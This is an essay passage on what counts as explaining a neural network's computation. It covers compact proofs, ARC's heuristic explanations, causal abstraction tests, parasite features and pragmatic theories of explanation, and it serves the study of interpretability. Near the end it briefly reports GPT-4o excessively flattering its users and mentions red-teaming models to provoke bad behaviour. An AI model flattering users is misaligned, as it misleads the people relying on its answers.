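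The objection is that a zip file of a network's weights is shorter than the weights and reproduces them perfectly, yet nobody thinks that zipping a file is a way to understand it. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online post that credits the objection to the user jake_mendel, suggests that a good explanation should also let us answer a question about one part of the network by reading a small part of the explanation. An ordinary zip file does not allow this, because later parts of it refer back to earlier ones. But codes that let us recover any piece of the original from only two places in the code must grow exponentially with the length of the original.

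One reader of the post suspected that zipping shrinks the weights mainly because computers store decimal numbers wastefully, and proposed zipping random numbers with the same bell-shaped distribution to see if they shrink as much. Another pointed out that a zip program treats the weights only as a list of numbers. If four entries of a matrix describe a rotation, for example, a single angle could replace them, but the program can't use that fact.

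Wilkenfeld answers that only the kinds of compression people can use amount to understanding. This also deals with a problem for Kitcher. Logicians can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The resulting system is more unified than the usual one, but people find it much harder to work with. However, Wilkenfeld's restriction ties the definition to human minds, which critics of the trace were trying to avoid.

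One answer that doesn't mention minds is to measure an explanation by the work it takes to get from the weights to the fact we want to explain. The zip file shortens the description of the weights but makes every derivation from it longer, because to find out which requests network A approves, we would have to unpack the file and then run the network on every request. The two-case proof shortens the derivation.

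### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for networks whose task was almost the same as network A's. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer of attention and a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences.

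The researchers examined one model's internals to see how it worked, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size, so the largest number receives most of the attention. The model then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

They used this knowledge to prove that a model is right on at least a given percentage of sequences. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy with a record of that calculation for the particular model. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies. These are the averages for three of them, next to the trivial proof.

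| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| State that accuracy is at least 0 | none | 0% |

The proof in the second row relies on a fact about models of this design. Such a model is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that keeps the original's largest and last numbers and uses at most one of its other numbers. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the third power of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth. The proof in the third row also uses the finding that attention rises with a number's size. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them, so they don't have to be checked one by one.

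Running the model on every sequence amounts to collecting traces, and it gives the exact accuracy. The researchers could write proofs millions of times shorter only because they had found out how the models work. To check the link between shorter proofs and understanding, they estimated how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Longer proofs tended to leave more. This count, which depends on the proof and the model but not on the reader, falls from about a billion for the first row to about 8,000 for the third.

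But the short proofs establish less. One shows only that a model errs on no more than 30 per cent of sequences, when it actually errs on fewer than one in a thousand, so the proof does little to explain why the model is so accurate. The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Besides a strong pattern, the attention weights contain many small deviations with no known pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When several matrices are multiplied together, that worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Some of the resulting proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about three in a million.

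The researchers also failed to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They had seen that the model copies the number it attends to, but not how its weights do this, so they had to multiply the matrices out. The proofs measured what the researchers already understood about the models and, as the researchers acknowledge, produced no new insight into them.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded this project, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a weaker alternative, the heuristic explanation, which is a best guess made by assuming there is no structure except where somebody has pointed some out. Mathematicians reason this way when they treat the digits of π as random and estimate that one in ten is a 0. Unlike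 a proof, this estimate changes if someone finds a pattern.

ARC compares such explanations by adding two quantities. The first is the surprise of the explanation, meaning how many things in it happened to work out by chance. The second is the surprise that remains in the phenomenon once we have the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

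ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. What would explain this?

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
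| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is a coin toss that came up TRUE. An OR gate is true for three of its four possible inputs, so once we know that the last gate is an OR, each output has a probability of 0.75. The surprise of each output is then log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, which comes to 106.25 bits for all 256. Stating that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of connections, and reduces the surprise by almost exactly as much. But with seven more bits, for the pairs of AND and OR gates, we can work out that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of the two is always true, and so is the OR of both.

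ARC proposes using this total to decide what counts as an explanation. It rules out short explanations that leave the phenomenon as surprising as before, and long ones that merely restate it. Defenders of the trace may like one consequence, which is that if a network has memorised a list of unconnected facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation of its answers, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. On this view, an explanation can be long, but it should be no longer than the structure of the phenomenon requires.

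### Explanations as long as the network

ARC has since moved further away from short explanations. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), its new goal is to estimate a network's average output on some set of inputs at least as well as running the network on random samples would. Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a disastrous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three would hold about once in a billion billion runs, so we would need about that many samples to see the output. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

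In this programme, an explanation is whatever extra information about a network's structure makes such estimates possible. It may be as large as the network and, ARC says, just as incomprehensible to a human, because an algorithm will read it. An explanation could yield the right estimate just by containing the right average, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

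The estimates must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network's average output is estimated as 0 from a simple argument, but 100 test runs all give 1. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic method would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep 0 as the estimated average for all the others until the explanation provides a reason to change it.

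ARC reported in 2025 that it could match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of a region bounded by randomly chosen planes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of ARC's work, describes an algorithm that beats sampling for networks with several layers and random weights. The algorithm calculates the statistics of each layer's values from those of the previous layer.

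However, a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, and progress on trained networks has been slower. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. ARC has mostly put on hold its older aim of detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for researchers who hope to understand a network completely. The largest one that ARC's team thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

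ARC's current guess is that the best way to convey a network's structure is some form of compression, but being short is not enough. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to recreate it. This is a very short description of a very large network, but somebody who wants to know why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop would have to run the whole training again, and would then have only the weights. ARC is considering a series of descriptions instead, each longer than the last but quicker to run. The work needed to get an answer out also mattered in the zip file example.

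### Can an exact account be simpler than the model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a model would equal the model. If so, every explanation simpler than a network must be wrong about it somewhere, and only the trace and the weights are completely accurate.

Rudin's remark holds only for models that have no shorter exact description. Network A is a counterexample, because "the output is the larger of the two inputs" is correct for every input and much shorter than the list of weights. This description equals the network in its outputs but not in its complexity, which is what matters here. Similarly, ARC's circuit has 15 gates, but one word describes its output exactly.

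Almost all possible models are incompressible, meaning that they have no exact description much shorter than a full table of their outputs. A model with eight yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, for example, is equivalent to a table of 256 answers, or 256 bits, and there are 2²⁵⁶ such tables. There are fewer than 2²⁴⁶ descriptions with fewer than 246 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has an exact description that is more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

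We can also calculate how often a much shorter account of an incompressible model must be wrong. Suppose the shortest exact description of a model's behaviour on 256 inputs takes 256 bits, and an account of it takes 128. We could reconstruct the whole table from the account and a list of the inputs it gets wrong, so together they must take at least about 256 bits, which leaves at least about 128 for the list. Stating the number of errors takes about 8 bits, and identifying 26 errors takes about 118 more, which is still too few. The account must therefore be wrong on at least 27 of the inputs, or more than one in ten. In general, the further an account's length falls below that of the shortest exact description, the more errors it must contain.

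We can't tell from this reasoning which kind of model a trained network is. Training works because the data contain regularities, so trained networks are not typical of all possible tables. We also can't settle the matter by looking for the shortest description, because no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, called its Kolmogorov complexity, for every string. As Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) point out, we can keep finding patterns in a file and making it smaller, but we can never declare the process finished. Failing to find a short exact account of Llama 3 therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

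### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. "The larger of the two inputs" is short because English has a word for "larger". Someone could invent a language in which the letter L stands for all 70 billion weights of a Llama model, and then describe the model in one letter. Prasetya called this trick gerrymandering.

The usual defence is to count the translator for the invented language as part of the description. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a program can translate one into the other. The shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages therefore differ by no more than the length of the translator, which stays the same whatever we describe. The translator for the invented language would have to contain the 70 billion weights, so the total description would be no shorter. Wilkenfeld relies on a similar point and holds that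 the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough.

For small objects, the choice of language can determine which description is shorter. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible next to Llama 3 but far longer than any description of network A. Surprise accounting depends in a similar way on the choice of alternatives. ARC counted one bit for the fact that the circuit's last gate is an OR, because it assumed that the only alternative was an AND. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if ARC had treated them all as equally likely, it would have counted four bits. Comparisons of length are objective once we have fixed a language and a set of alternatives, but we can't use them to choose between two explanations whose lengths are close.

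Length cannot always decide between two explanations. For every request, Network A's output equals both x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), which are equally short. Only the first formula contains a quantity that the network calculates, because hidden unit h1 computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and no hidden unit computes ReLU(x2 − x1).

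## Can a simpler account be shown to match the computation?

The formula that network A does not use, x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), describes the workings of a different network. Call it network B. Its hidden units compute

- h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1)
- h3 = ReLU(−x1)

and the output is again y = h1 + h2 − h3. Here h2 − h3 always equals x1, and h1 adds the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, so network B also outputs the larger of its two inputs. The two networks make the same decision on every request, but their traces for (3, 1) differ.

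| | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Network A starts from x2 = 1 and adds 2, while network B starts from x1 = 3 and adds 0. Suppose we explain the approval by saying that the network took x2 and added the amount by which x1 exceeds x2. This is true of network A but false of network B, and we couldn't discover that by comparing their outputs, no matter how many we compared. A fault that fixed h1 at 0 would reveal the difference, because network A would then output 1 for this request and reject it, whereas network B would still output 3 and approve it.

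### Agreement in outputs and agreement in steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, the intermediate values it gives for each layer must also be close to the network's own over a given range of inputs. For the input (3, 1), the account "take x2 and add the excess" gives the intermediate values 1 and 2, which appear in network A but not in network B.

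Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an account should match the network's "ur-explanation" (from the German prefix for "original"), an idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They claim that a network has only one. Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that it would be a miracle if our best theories predicted so much so well while being badly wrong about the world. They first argue that it would be a miracle if a network predicted well on new data while its internal values corresponded to nothing in the world, and conclude that there is real structure inside it to find. They then argue that if a researcher's account correctly predicts the values in every layer, and the values behave as representations when someone intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if the account were far from that structure.

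Both steps support the claim that there is something to match, but neither shows that there is only one such thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there is only one without much further argument. Networks A and B are equally successful but have different internal values, so a network's success at a task is little evidence about which account of its internals is right.

Their definition of explanatory faithfulness also implies that no account can be more faithful to the network than the trace, because the trace's intermediate values are the network's own.

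Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not a larger system that may also pick tokens at random, use tools or combine several models.
- Ontic: the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but no steps.
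- Falsifiable: some observation could show it to be wrong.

The trace seems to meet all four conditions. It covers the forward pass, which ends before any token is drawn. Its numbers are values that the machine stores. It leaves out no steps, and anyone who reruns the network can catch a wrong entry. "The network outputs the larger number", which most people would rather hear, fails the third condition because it names no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the conditions to separate mechanistic interpretability from neighbouring kinds of research, not to pick out good explanations. Since the trace seems to meet them, a critic has to object to it on other grounds.

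The critic wants an account that is shorter than the trace but still gets the steps right. We can read such an account off the formulas for network A, but for a larger network, somebody has to guess the algorithm and then test the guess.

### Copying a value from one run into another

The usual test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define what it means for a system, such as a neural network or a brain, to implement an algorithm. Under this definition, interventions on matching parts of the system and the algorithm must have matching effects.

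Suppose we guess that network A follows a two-step algorithm, which calculates the excess of x1 over x2 (or 0 if there is none) and then adds that excess to x2. We also guess that h1 holds the excess. We can test this with an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on one input, called the base. For (3, 1), the hidden units are 2, 1 and 0.
2. Run it on a second input, called the source. For (7, 2), h1 is 5.
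3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h1 with the 5 from the source and let the rest of the computation continue. The output is 5 + 1 − 0 = 6.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. The excess from the source is 5 and x2 from the base is 1, so the algorithm also gives 6.

The number 6 does not occur among the inputs, so we could not have predicted it from knowing only that the network outputs the larger number. For network A, we can also prove that the prediction holds for any two inputs, because the output after the swap is the source's h1 plus the base's x2.

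The same swap in network B leaves the output at 3, because h1 is 0 in both runs. Copying other hidden units doesn't produce 6 either. There are seven ways to choose which of the three to copy, and with these two inputs each gives 3 or 7. Network B therefore does not implement this algorithm in its hidden units. It does implement the mirror image, which adds the excess of x2 over x1 to x1. With the source (2, 7), that algorithm predicts 3 + 5 = 8, and copying h1 gives 8.

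We can write the general condition as

τ(run(N, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

where N is the network, H is the simpler algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the network into a state of the algorithm. It must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. If this holds for all the interventions in question, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

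One algorithm passes in both networks: calculate the larger number in a single step, then output it. If we treat all three hidden units as one value and copy them together, the output is always the larger number from the source, as predicted. This account is less detailed than the others but doesn't contradict them. The test checks each account at its own level of detail, so several accounts of one network can pass without conflicting.

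### Values that no single unit holds

Trained networks often spread the quantity we are looking for over several units. Suppose one unit holds a + b and another a − b. Neither holds a by itself, but half their sum is a. We can convert the two values into a and b, replace a with its value from the source, and convert back. The network then continues as if only a had changed. Researchers call such a conversion an alignment map.

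Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that shows two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no group of units that represented the comparison within either pair. They did find these comparisons after rotating the space of a layer's values, which means replacing the values with weighted sums of them in a way that preserves all distances.

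Researchers can find the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search, which starts from an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They then measure how often the predictions are right on new pairs of inputs, a share called the interchange intervention accuracy. The method makes the test practical for large networks, but it also means that researchers train the translation to pass the test that is supposed to support it.

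### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively.

They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent from layer to layer. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average.

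They also searched in the other direction, starting with algorithms. They listed 56 formulas for XOR, chose two, and looked for groups of units that passed interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways. Together, the two searches produced about 45,700 accounts of one tiny network.

The conflict is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Méloux and colleagues count different locations as incompatible, but a value that the first hidden layer calculates can pass unchanged through the second, so finding it in both places is no contradiction. The 85 circuits are also weaker evidence than the 159 mappings, because removing most of a network and checking the answers mainly tests outputs. The success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss. The network may calculate the intermediate results of both side by side, in which case neither algorithm is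 the single account that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to match.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

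Choosing the simplest account does not help much, since many were equally simple and it would be strange to reject one for using a single extra unit. Méloux and colleagues see two alternatives. We could accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network, or we could require an account to cover all of the network's internal states and justify causally whatever it leaves out. The two-step algorithm for network A comes close to meeting the stricter requirement because it accounts for every unit: h1 holds the excess, and h2 and h3 together hold x2.

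### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Méloux and colleagues searched only among groups of whole units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
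- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some combination of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

A map of unlimited complexity can in effect recover the whole input from a layer, run the algorithm in place of the network, and write back whatever values will make the later layers produce the predicted output.

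The theorem does not apply to networks A and B because they violate its second assumption. Network B's hidden units are 0, 3 and 0 for both (3, 1) and (3, 2), but x1 exceeds x2 by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. No map, however complicated, can recover that difference from the hidden units. Other small networks that discard information are exempt for the same reason, but Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models mostly are not. They prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep every input distinct, if we ignore rounding.

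They also tested how easily such maps can be found in untrained networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, one such network reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent with the most complex map. But for an algorithm that begins by storing a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent even in trained networks, apparently because the map was still not powerful enough.

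Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. They used Pythia models, a family published for research, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models read a text in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and they have to continue it with the recipient's name. The algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a complex map, the researchers could align this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which don't learn the task even when fully trained. An untrained model can't do the task, so the near-perfect alignment shows only that the map can do it.

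### Simpler maps and new inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store information in linear form. This restriction worked roughly as hoped in the largest of these Pythia models. Linear maps fitted poorly at first and improved as the model learned the task, which it began to do after about 3,000 training steps.

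But allowing only linear maps is justified only if the network stores its information linearly. Some small networks store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate, so a researcher who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the information is missing. If we allow more complex maps, we need a rule for when to stop, and Sutter and colleagues have none. They say their results incline them towards linear maps, but they admit they cannot justify this preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even they may supply some of the answer.

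Another remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map with one set of names, and it failed when they tested it with another. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on the new ones.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this remedy. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation. If we wanted to explain only one precisely limited behaviour of one network at one moment, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for. But we rarely want only that. We usually want to know what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is little help with either.

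Huang and colleagues studied models that judge whether a price lies within a given range. They used linear maps to locate the variables involved, and these variables helped to predict whether a model would still answer correctly when, for example, the currency changed to Turkish lira. In such cases, we can learn something from an account of a network's steps that we can't learn from its past outputs.

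The standard therefore depends on what is being explained. If we ask only why network A approved the request (3, 1), the account does not need to cover any other request, so the trace is as good as any other faithful account. If we ask why the network approves requests of a certain kind, a faithful account must also hold for requests that were not used to find it.

### A unit that nothing uses

A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), shows that even a linear map can make a piece of information appear to control the output when the network never uses it. A small addition to network A shows how.

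Suppose we add a fourth hidden unit, h4 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of 0, so it has no effect on any output. We describe h1 and h4 by their sum, s = h1 + h4, and their difference, t = h1 − h4. This linear map is invertible, because h1 = (s + t)/2 and h4 = (s − t)/2. We then copy s from the source (7, 5) into the base (3, 1).

| | h1 | h4 | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
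| Source (7, 5) | 2 | 7 | 9 | −5 | 7 |
| Base with s from the source | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 | 5 |

The unit h1 was 2 in both runs, so the two values of s differ only because of h4. The swap still raises the output from 3 to 5, because the map passed the information in h4 to h1. This makes it look as if the network itself uses that information.

Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for the combination of a direction that separates inputs by some property and an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can connect the two directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

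They then looked for parasites in real models. In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number ("the man is", "the men are") but not in gender. They nevertheless trained a map for Pythia-1b under which replacing a masculine subject's value with a feminine one pushed the model from "is" towards "are". The map was barely more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated a layer's values and then applied a further linear change to only two of them.

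Their second case is more worrying than this nonsensical rule because a researcher might well believe it. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, carry the one, and get 91. One hypothesis in a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability is that language models do the same and store the carried one as a separate value. If so, copying that value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a value in Llama 3.1 8B, but with the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found one in layer 20 that worked well.

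They then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy at two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. A model that relied on this value for carrying should have made far more mistakes. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't rely on it, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

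The case shows why agreement in steps matters. A researcher who relied on interchange interventions alone could have concluded that Llama uses the school method of carrying the one, which is also how some language models wrongly describe their own additions.

Testing on new prompts of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, since the researchers measured these effects on prompts held out of training. Mapping where the prompts lie did expose it. When a model really uses a feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, prompts with singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, both kinds of prompt lay in a neutral zone, and the output changed only along a direction perpendicular to the one that separated them. To show that a network contains an algorithm,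 researchers therefore have to check the effects of swapping a value, whether the network needs that value, and whether the swap puts the network into a state that such inputs normally produce.

### How far this works in large language models

Each algorithm in these tests covers one narrow skill, such as adding two-digit numbers or completing a sentence with the right name, and none comes close to accounting for everything a model does with a text. Geiger and colleagues list similar research on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and several other skills, nearly all of which assumes that the relevant values are linear. As of 2025, they knew of no one who had shown that a pretrained large language model stores such a variable in non-linear form. *Parasite Features* implies that a high score on interchange interventions is not enough to establish these findings, though it does not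 refute them.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts, who helped develop distributed alignment search, rejects the view that networks are too complex to explain. Potts points out that they are closed, deterministic systems and that biologists manage with much harder ones. Potts also lists practical gains. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

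Potts could not name a case where interpretability had succeeded on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users extremely, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular weights. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to provoke bad behaviour. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because such tests will eventually stop being enough.

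## Is an explanation always an explanation to someone?

Interchange interventions test an account of a network against the network itself, regardless of who receives the account. Defenders of pragmatic theories object that an explanation is an answer someone gives to someone else's question, so we can't say whether a text is an explanation until we know the question and the listener.

If they are right, critics of the trace cannot meet the challenge, because it requires a property that the trace lacks for every reader, and no text is an explanation for every reader. The defender of the trace is no better off, because the trace could not be a complete explanation in itself either.

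### Approved rather than what?

The best-known theory of this kind comes from van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. An explanation, on this theory, is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact in question, such as the approval of the request (3, 1).
- The contrast class consists of the topic and the alternatives that the questioner has in mind.
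- The relevance relation determines what kind of fact counts as a reason.

A direct answer states that the topic is true, in contrast to the alternatives, because of some further fact that is relevant in the sense the questioner intended. The same words can therefore express different questions, so three people who all ask why the system approved (3, 1) might need three different answers.

| Question | Alternative in mind | Answer |
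|---|---|---|
| Why did the system approve the request rather than refuse it? | Refusing (3, 1) | x1 was at least 2 |
| Why did it approve this request but not (1, −2)? | Treating both requests alike | The larger number is 3 here and only 1 there |
| Why is an output of 3 enough? | A higher threshold, such as 4 | The developers' reason for choosing 2 |

The trace is the same no matter who asks. It contains the answer to the first question, along with irrelevant facts such as x2 = 1. Answering the second question also requires the output for the other request, and the trace does not contain the answer to the third.

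Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research found that in everyday life, people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear a few selected causes, not all of them. This is good evidence about what people want from an explanation, but people also want and accept explanations that are wrong. Páez complains that researchers who use pragmatic theories in AI tend to study how people use the concept of explanation without much concern for how they should use it.

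Van Fraassen's theory also allows a shadow to help explain a height, which most philosophers reject in the flagpole example. In his story, a guest having tea on a terrace asks why a nearby tower must have such a long shadow. According to one account of the tower's history, the builder chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace. If the question is what the builder was trying to achieve, the length of the shadow helps to explain the height of the tower. A critic can reply that the builder's wish explains the height, and that the shadow is relevant only because the wish was about it.

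### Does relative mean subjective?

In 1987, Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen put too few limits on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why the system approved (3, 1) and regards only the positions of the planets as relevant. "Because Mars was in Leo" might be true, and it is relevant in the sense intended. If any relation is allowed, anything can explain anything. If only some are allowed, theories that capture the right ones have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which van Fraassen does not accept. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that this criticism misunderstands the role of context in van Fraassen's theory.

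We can rule out the planets as an explanation of network A's decision without settling that dispute. The network would have approved the request wherever Mars had been, so the position of Mars made no difference to the decision and is irrelevant whatever the questioner believes.

An explanation can depend on the question without depending on what the questioner believes, just as the time of sunrise depends on where you are but not on anyone's opinion. Whatever the questioner believes, the input x2 is irrelevant to why the system approved (3, 1) but relevant to why the output was exactly 3. Critics of the trace can therefore meet the challenge, but they have to state the question first and then name what the trace lacks as an answer to it.

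Erasmus and colleagues could accept this much, since a contrast class only makes the explanandum more precise. But they reject the idea that an explanation must also suit its listener. According to Páez, they pass over theories based on what-if questions because they consider them highly pragmatic and therefore incompatible with the indefeasibility thesis, which says that added complexity never stops an explanation from being one. The two do conflict if an explanation has to be within the listener's grasp, because a text that was made long enough would then no longer be an explanation. But this conflict counts against pragmatic theories only if the thesis is true, as Páez points out, and that is part of what is in dispute.

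Erasmus and colleagues have a better reply in their distinction between explanation and understanding. An explanation can still be an explanation when nobody understands it, just as a lecture in Finnish is still a lecture when nobody in the room speaks Finnish. This reply is consistent, but people who ask for explainable AI usually want an explanation that somebody can use. We then need to know whether there is any objective way to tell if someone can understand a text.

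### Could a person do the sums?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the parameters, the person should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

Lipton concedes that what counts as a reasonable amount of time is subjective, but adds that people's limited mental capacity means they can disagree by only several orders of magnitude. Suppose one reader will spend at most a minute on the calculations and another will spend a week. At one operation per second, the first could follow 60 operations and the second about 600,000, or ten thousand times as many.

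| Model | Time for one prediction | Within a minute? | Within a week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 21 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | About five and a half hours | No | Yes |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion weights | About 4,400 years for one token | No | No |

The two readers disagree only about the linear model. The standard is vague, but even a very generous reader could not call Llama 3 simulatable under it.

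The example also shows why Lipton denies that linear models are interpretable by nature. A large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, but each prediction takes only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

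In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) calls simulatable models "fathomable" and places them at the top of a scale. Large linear models and long lists of rules are not fathomable, but they are "intelligible" because people can still inspect them piece by piece. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible, and Zerilli puts them in the same class as human beings. They are merely "tractable", meaning that they consist of operations we can compute, and in this purely formal sense a network is a "mathematical glass box". The trace lets us see into that box, but Zerilli maintains that this does not show how the system reaches its conclusions in particular cases.

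However, the scale treats two properties as one. Zerilli says a model is fathomable if it is linear and has few inputs, but anyone can work through network A in under a minute even though it is non-linear.

A more serious limitation of simulatability as a standard for explanation is that a person can simulate network A without noticing that it outputs the larger number. The standard therefore rules out the trace of Llama 3 for being too long, but it gives us no reason to want anything other than the trace when the network is small.

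### Understanding as an ability

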